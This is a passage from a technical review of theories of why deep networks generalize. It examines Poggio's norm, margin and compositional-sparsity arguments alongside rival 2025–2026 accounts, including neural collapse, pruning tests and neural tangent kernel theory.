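The 2023 paper also derives two patterns in the trained weights. One is a bias toward low rank, meaning that every row of a weight matrix is a combination of the same few rows. For a single training example, the gradient of the output with respect to one layer is a matrix of rank one. Suppose stochastic gradient descent with weight decay reached a point where no small batch would change the weights. Comparing two batches that differ in one example would then show that the layer is a combination of at most two such gradients, so its rank could not exceed two. Networks with such low rank usually cannot fit the data, so training never settles completely, and the weights keep fluctuating with a bias toward low rank. The argument fails without weight decay, because at an exact fit the gradient of the loss is zero on every batch.

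Poggio and Liao conjectured in 2021 that rank plays no part in generalization, but according to the 2023 abstract, low rank should improve it. *SGD and Weight Decay Secretly Minimize the Rank of Your Neural Network* (2024 version), by Galanti, Poggio and others, derives the bias toward low rank without assuming convergence. It reports that the bias has only a marginal effect on test performance, which favors the 2021 conjecture.

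The other pattern is neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. When training continues after the training error reaches zero, the last hidden layer's outputs for all training images of a class converge to one point, the class mean. The class means become equally distant from their common center, and the angles between them, measured from that center, become equal, with a cosine of −1/9 when there are ten classes. The weights of the last layer line up with these means, and the network in effect assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

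Xu and colleagues derive neural collapse from the fact that, in their model, the loss is smallest when all margins are equal. Most earlier proofs treated the last hidden layer's outputs as variables that training could set freely. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) has since proved neural collapse for gradient descent on whole networks with a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end.

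Neural collapse gives little support to the third premise, however. The derivation by Xu and colleagues applies equally to random labels, and experiments have confirmed that networks trained on such labels show neural collapse too. The 2023 paper therefore concludes that neural collapse has no direct relation to generalization.

### Norms and margins as predictors of test error

If small norms explain good predictions, they should help to identify the networks that predict well. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks trained with systematically varied settings. Many norm-based measures were poor indicators of how well the networks generalized, and some ranked the networks in the wrong order. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such studies have found little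 evidence that norms and margins correlate well with generalization.

One reply is that Poggio's claim concerns different solutions for the same network and the same data, whereas Jiang and colleagues also compared different architectures. But *Dynamics in Deep Classifiers Trained with the Square Loss* reports a test that holds both fixed, training one architecture on the same two CIFAR-10 classes from several initial scales, with ten runs at each. With weight decay, a larger average margin went with lower test accuracy (R² = 0.94, over four scales). Without weight decay, there was no relationship (R² = 0.004). Margins did fall as test error rose when 20% to 80% of the labels were randomized, but that comparison doesn't test the claim because it changes the data.

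The authors answer that an upper bound permits such reversals, and that the differences in margin were small. Both points are fair, but they also mean the bound doesn't explain why one of these networks predicts better than another. The authors conjecture that a full explanation needs sparsity as well as margin.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that norms can grow so quickly with the training set that bounds based on them get worse while test error falls. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10, measured without normalizing the weights. Test error fell in proportion to m^(−0.43), where m is the number of training examples, while two well-known norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times the data, the error fell by a factor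 of about 2.7 and the bounds rose by a factor of at least about 4.8. The problem was less severe with larger batches. *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, a 2021 thesis, considers whether unusual margins near the training points could cause the problem, but reports no strong evidence that they do.

Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the technique of bounding the gap for every function in a class at once, as Rademacher bounds do. They construct examples in which gradient descent finds classifiers with test error below a small ε, yet any two-sided uniform convergence bound on the gap exceeds 1 − ε. This holds even if the class contains only classifiers found by gradient descent that predict well. In their linear example, each classifier does well on new data but misclassifies a copy of its training set in which the noise in every input is reversed. These copies are just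 as probable as the original training sets, so the largest gap in the class is close to 1.

This result does not refute Poggio's argument. Leave-one-out stability is a different technique from uniform convergence, and Nagarajan and Kolter exempt training with explicit regularization such as weight decay, which is the setting of the group's later bounds. Their result counts more against the 2019 version of the theory, which combined Rademacher bounds with gradient descent without an explicit penalty.

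### Good predictions without gradient descent

Another objection is that the choice gradient descent makes may not matter much. Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained networks on small image-classification problems without using gradients. In the simplest method, they drew random weights until a network fit the training data. These networks predicted new images about as well as networks trained by gradient descent. Random drawing works only for very small training sets, so the result may not carry over to networks of practical size. Where it does hold, most weights that fit the data predict well, so a preference for minimum-norm solutions isn't needed to explain good predictions.

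Mingard and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, offer a possible reason for this. They studied networks that compute any of the 2¹²⁸ yes-or-no functions of seven binary inputs. Random weights produced simple functions far more often than complex ones. From these frequencies and how well each function fits the data, they closely predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent would find. Drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakened the tendency toward simple functions, and the trained networks then predicted simple targets less well. On this account, much of the simplicity that Poggio attributes to gradient descent comes from the architecture and the initial weights.

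## Sparse structure in the learned function, and rival theories

A small norm can help a network predict only if the data have structure that small-norm networks capture. Poggio thinks they do, because useful functions are composed of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables. This idea, called compositional sparsity, goes back to the group's first memo on deep networks in 2016, and Poggio relies on it for most of his explanation in his papers of 2025 and 2026.

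### The curse of dimensionality

Tabulating a function at ten values of each variable takes 10 entries for one variable, 100 for two, and 100 million for eight. This exponential growth is called the curse of dimensionality, and it is slower for smooth functions but still exponential. If a function of n variables has m bounded derivatives, approximating it with an error of at most ε takes on the order of ε^(−n/m) adjustable numbers. For 1,000 variables, one derivative and an error of 0.1, *A Perspective* (Poggio, 2026) gives the number as 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

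Some functions escape the curse because of their structure. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper that Poggio co-wrote, call a function compositionally sparse if one can build it from a moderate number of simpler functions, each with no more than a small, fixed number of inputs. "Moderate" means at most some fixed power of n. A binary tree on eight variables is the usual example:

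f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)) )

Seven functions of two variables can be composed into one function f of eight variables. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), which lists the language model GPT-5 as co-author, gives an example in which each two-variable function h multiplies its inputs, so f is the product of all eight variables.

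Hrushikesh Mhaskar, Poggio and others proved theorems about how many units a network needs to approximate such trees when every h has smoothness m. A shallow network, with one hidden layer, needs on the order of ε^(−n/m) units, while a deep network whose connections match the tree needs on the order of (n − 1)·ε^(−2/m). The table gives these counts for ε = 0.1 and m = 2, ignoring constants.

| Variables | Units in a shallow network | Units in a matching deep network |
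|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10,000 | 70 |
| 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 990 |

A binary tree with n inputs has n − 1 functions, each of two variables, so the deep network needs only 10 units per function in this example. Errors in the lower functions pass up through the higher ones. If each level at most doubles the errors it receives, an error of ε per function in the three-level, eight-variable tree becomes at most (1 + 2 + 4)·ε at the output.

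The count for shallow networks is a worst case over all functions of the given smoothness, and some tree-structured functions need far fewer units. For example, the sum of 100 variables fits the tree, but two ReLU units compute it exactly. The count for deep networks holds only if the connections match the function's structure, so either engineers must know that structure or training must find it.

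For images, engineers know part of this structure. Danhofer and colleagues credit the success of convolutional networks to each unit taking input from only a small patch, rather than to reusing the same weights on every patch. That would fit the 35-point gap between Inception and the network with one hidden layer in Zhang's experiments, though the two networks differ in other ways.

### Every efficiently computable function is sparse

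Danhofer and colleagues prove that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, as Poggio and Maia Fraser conjectured in 2024. A function is efficiently computable if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can calculate it in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. At each step, the new content of a memory cell depends on a few neighboring cells and the machine's internal state. Writing out all the steps therefore gives a circuit of polynomial size in which every gate has only a few inputs. Replacing each gate with a small group of units turns the circuit into a sparse deep network.

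The theorem is too general to explain much by itself. It concerns families of functions whose inputs grow longer, and it does not distinguish the true CIFAR-10 labels from random ones. A program can store 50,000 random labels in a table, and a circuit with about as many gates as the training images have bits can look them up. So sparsity in this general sense cannot separate learnable labels from unlearnable ones. The number of parts and how they fit together must also matter.

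Sparse connections also tighten the bounds on the generalization gap. When a layer applies the same filter to N separate patches, the norm of its full weight matrix is √N times that of the filter. In 2023, Tomer Galanti, Mengjia Xu and others derived bounds that account for this repetition. According to Poggio, the layer's contribution to the Rademacher complexity falls by a factor of √N, or 8 for 64 patches. The bounds were still not informative in the group's six-layer experiment.

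*A Perspective* goes further and argues that sparsity explains why deep networks approximate, train and generalize well. Poggio argues that gradient descent avoids the curse of dimensionality because a sparse function needs only polynomially many parameters. But even a small set of parameters can be hard to find, and Poggio adds that training often needs a large, dense network to find the sparse solution.

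Poggio also derives a test involving transformers, the networks behind language models. Their feed-forward layers process each position in the text separately. If the theory is right, researchers should be able to delete weights from these layers until each unit's number of connections is proportional to k, the number of inputs to each simple function, with minimal retraining and no loss of accuracy. Poggio mentions evidence, without naming studies, that language models can in some cases lose up to 99% of their weights and still work well.

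The test is imprecise because nobody knows k for language. The prediction also does not follow from the theorem, which guarantees that some sparse network computes the function but not that the trained network is close to that network. A failure of pruning would therefore not refute the theorem.

### Easy to compute, hard to learn

The existence of a sparse representation does not guarantee that gradient descent will find it. Suppose again that the function is a product of variables, now each +1 or −1. The product is then a parity, equal to −1 when an odd number of the inputs are −1. Suppose also that the label is the product of an unknown subset of n variables.

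With the square loss, the gradient for a weight w depends on the subset only through the correlation between the label and ∂f/∂w. The 2ⁿ possible parities are uncorrelated with one another, so their squared correlations with ∂f/∂w sum to the average of (∂f/∂w)². A typical correlation is therefore smaller than ∂f/∂w by a factor of about 2^(n/2). For n = 100 this factor is about 10¹⁵, and gradient descent needs around 10³⁰ examples to distinguish such a small signal from sampling noise. Gaussian elimination can recover the subset from little more than 100 examples, because each label gives a linear equation.

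In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to construct functions that anyone with a secret key can compute quickly but that look random to everyone else. The construction assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn from examples every function that has a small circuit, even though all such functions are compositionally sparse. Danhofer and colleagues raise this objection themselves and conclude that sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but does not guarantee efficient learning.

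Their reply is to change the data so that the training set also records the output of every simple function in some decomposition. A learner can then fit the parts one at a time. For a parity, recording the running product would be enough, because each new value depends only on the previous value and one more variable. Text often spells out such intermediate steps. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that this is why language models solve harder problems when they write out their reasoning before answering.

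But someone has to supply those steps, and they contain much of the solution. CIFAR-10 provides images and labels but no intermediate steps, so the reply does not explain the networks in the original puzzle.

Networks can learn some sparse functions without such help. In a staircase function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, each term multiplies the previous one by a new variable, so a network can learn x₁ first and build on it. Emmanuel Abbe and others proved that stochastic gradient descent, applied layer by layer to specialized networks, learns functions of this kind in polynomial time. Danhofer and colleagues list as an open question whether stochastic gradient descent can discover the parts of sparse functions more generally.

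### Genericity

To explain why gradients find the structure in practice, Poggio (2026), in *Thirty Brief Lectures on Foundations of Deep Learning*, proposes a second principle, genericity. The lectures are a draft that Poggio wrote with the language models Gemini and ChatGPT. The idea is that the choice of origin for the coordinates is arbitrary, so a function from the real world should not depend on a special choice. The pure product x₁x₂ does. Shifting both inputs by a gives

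(x₁ + a)(x₂ + a) = x₁x₂ + a·x₁ + a·x₂ + a²

The shifted function has linear terms, which gradient descent can detect and build on. Parities without such terms are exceptions, and Poggio expects them not to arise in real problems.

How much this helps depends on the size of the linear terms. For a product of n variables, each linear term has coefficient a^(n−1). With a = 0.5, that is about 0.008 for eight variables but about 10⁻³⁰ for 100, which is too small to detect in any training run. Genericity must therefore be stated quantitatively before it can explain fast learning.

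The prologue of the lectures presents both principles as "logical inevitabilities", but a later chapter is titled "More on Genericity Conjecture" and includes a section on missing ingredients. "Conjecture" is the better word, since an arbitrary origin does not by itself determine which functions occur in the world.

### Does training find sparse structure?

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied a case where a sparse solution is known to exist. On the website Picbreeder, users bred pictures by choosing among mutated networks, and some of the resulting networks are sparse, with parts that correspond to recognizable features of the picture. Do and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to draw three of these pictures (a skull, a butterfly and an apple) by computing the color of each pixel from its position. They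 scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the object. The score is the share of nonzero weights for which the model answered yes.

Gradient descent can match such pictures closely without recovering their structure. Even when Do and colleagues kept the evolved network's wiring and retrained the remaining weights, they recovered only part of that structure. Pruning helped when it removed units whose outputs nearly duplicated those of other units, in one case cutting a network from 5,477 weights to 343. Networks pruned to the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero on all three pictures. For each picture, the score also peaked at a particular number of layers and dropped quickly with more or fewer.

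Do and colleagues adopt Danhofer and colleagues' definition of sparsity, but they describe the gap in that theory as "Existence is not emergence." Their experiments support this point, at least for small networks that each draw a single picture. Because the score measures how a network organizes its weights rather than how well it predicts new examples, the study leaves open whether the sparse networks would generalize better.

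Their mathematical explanation is less convincing. They compare the volume of all weights that fit the picture with the volume of those that also have sparse connections, and infer that almost all good fits are sparse when the width and depth are just right. But their definition of sparse connections requires many weights to be exactly zero, and the set of such weights has zero volume, even at the supposed optimum.

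### Sparse targets and small norms

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, including Poggio, 2026) connects sparsity with the norm-based half of Poggio's account. Earlier guarantees for learning sparse functions required fewer weights than examples, which excludes overparameterized networks. Huang and colleagues instead limit K, the product of the layers' norms, and allow networks of any width.

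The proof balances two sources of error. A larger K allows a closer approximation to the sparse target, leaving an excess loss of order K^(−γ), where γ depends on the smoothness of the simple functions, their number of inputs and the depth of the composition. But it also raises the Rademacher complexity, which is at most of order K/√N for N training examples. The two terms balance when K grows like N^(1/(2γ+2)), and the excess loss then falls at least as fast as N^(−γ/(2γ+2)).

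This is a conditional version of the third premise. A small norm and a smooth, sparse target together guarantee a low expected loss once there is enough data.

The amount of training data needed can be very large. The table shows the factor by which the training set must grow to halve the guaranteed excess loss. It compares the result for binary trees with smoothness 2 to the best possible rate for functions of the same smoothness without any sparsity.

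| Variables | Sparse target, norm-limited network | No sparsity, best possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2¹⁴, or about 16,000 | 2³, or 8 |
| 128 | 2³⁰, or about 10⁹ | 2³³, or about 9 × 10⁹ |
| 1,024 | 2⁴², or about 4 × 10¹² | 2²⁵⁷, or about 2 × 10⁷⁷ |

For eight variables, the new guarantee is far worse than one that ignores sparsity, and it becomes better only above roughly 100 variables. With 1,024 variables its advantage is enormous, but it still requires an unrealistic amount of data. Huang and colleagues do not know whether their rates are the best possible, so real networks may do much better.

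The guarantee also applies to the network that fits best under an explicit limit on the norm. Gradient descent may not find that network, and training without that limit may end at a different norm. Huang and colleagues say the connection to implicit regularization is largely an open question.

### Other theories in 2026

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) want a theory modeled on physics, which they call learning mechanics. It would accurately predict average behavior instead of giving worst-case guarantees. They point to five kinds of progress: models simple enough to solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, empirical laws relating loss to network and dataset size, rules for choosing training settings, and patterns that very different networks share. Learning mechanics is more a research program than a solution to the puzzle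 of overparameterized networks. Their introductory examples include neither margin maximization nor compositional sparsity.

*Quick Paper Review*, an online response, doubts that such work has been of much practical use beyond rules for adjusting training settings as networks grow. A commenter on the response argues that the field instead needs a theory of data. Compositional sparsity is a candidate, but the commenter also thinks that current claims about sparse, hierarchical structure in data are too imprecise to falsify easily. Poggio's pruning test has the same problem.

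In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) address the original puzzle more directly. They follow the network's outputs instead of its weights, using the empirical neural tangent kernel, a table of how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. Training quickly corrects errors along directions where this kernel has large eigenvalues and barely reduces errors where the eigenvalues are close to zero. Litman and Guo prove that directions in which training cannot change the outputs at all have no effect on predictions for new inputs, so label noise in those directions does not make the predictions worse.

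They argue that along the other directions, stochastic gradient descent favors real patterns over noise. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to the training time T. Random differences between batches partly cancel, so their effect grows only like √T. In one experiment the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, so the network was far from the fixed-kernel case that earlier theories cover. The changes in its training outputs still predicted the changes in its test outputs, with a correlation of 0.991.

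This theory offers an account of double descent and harmless overfitting that does not depend on reaching a minimum norm. However, the account is incomplete for networks with zero training error, which is where Poggio's argument begins. If such a network was trained on noisy labels, it has corrected all its errors, so no noise remains in the harmless directions and the explanation has to rely on the difference between patterns and noise. The proof of that part assumes that replacing training examples changes the relevant gradients very little. The theory therefore assumes stability, which Poggio tried to derive from minimum norm. Litman and Guo's review of earlier theories covers norm-based bounds, stability and kernels, but none of Poggio's work.

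*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), by Li and Xu, takes a geometric approach and studies individual trained networks rather than a whole class. It draws on research on sharp minima, fractal dimensions and low-rank features.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of the field in more than 300 pages, has one chapter on implicit regularization and two on approximation, but its bibliography has no entry for Poggio. Zhao cites Soudry and colleagues, and related work by Suriya Gunasekar and others, for the idea that training selects simple solutions. The omission is not evidence against Poggio's theory, nor do Do and colleagues endorse the theory by using compositional sparsity. Zhao's comparison of theories identifies two limitations that apply to Poggio's account. Approximation theory does not specify how training finds a good network, and the solution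 that implicit regularization selects is sensitive to the loss, the parameterization and the path of training.
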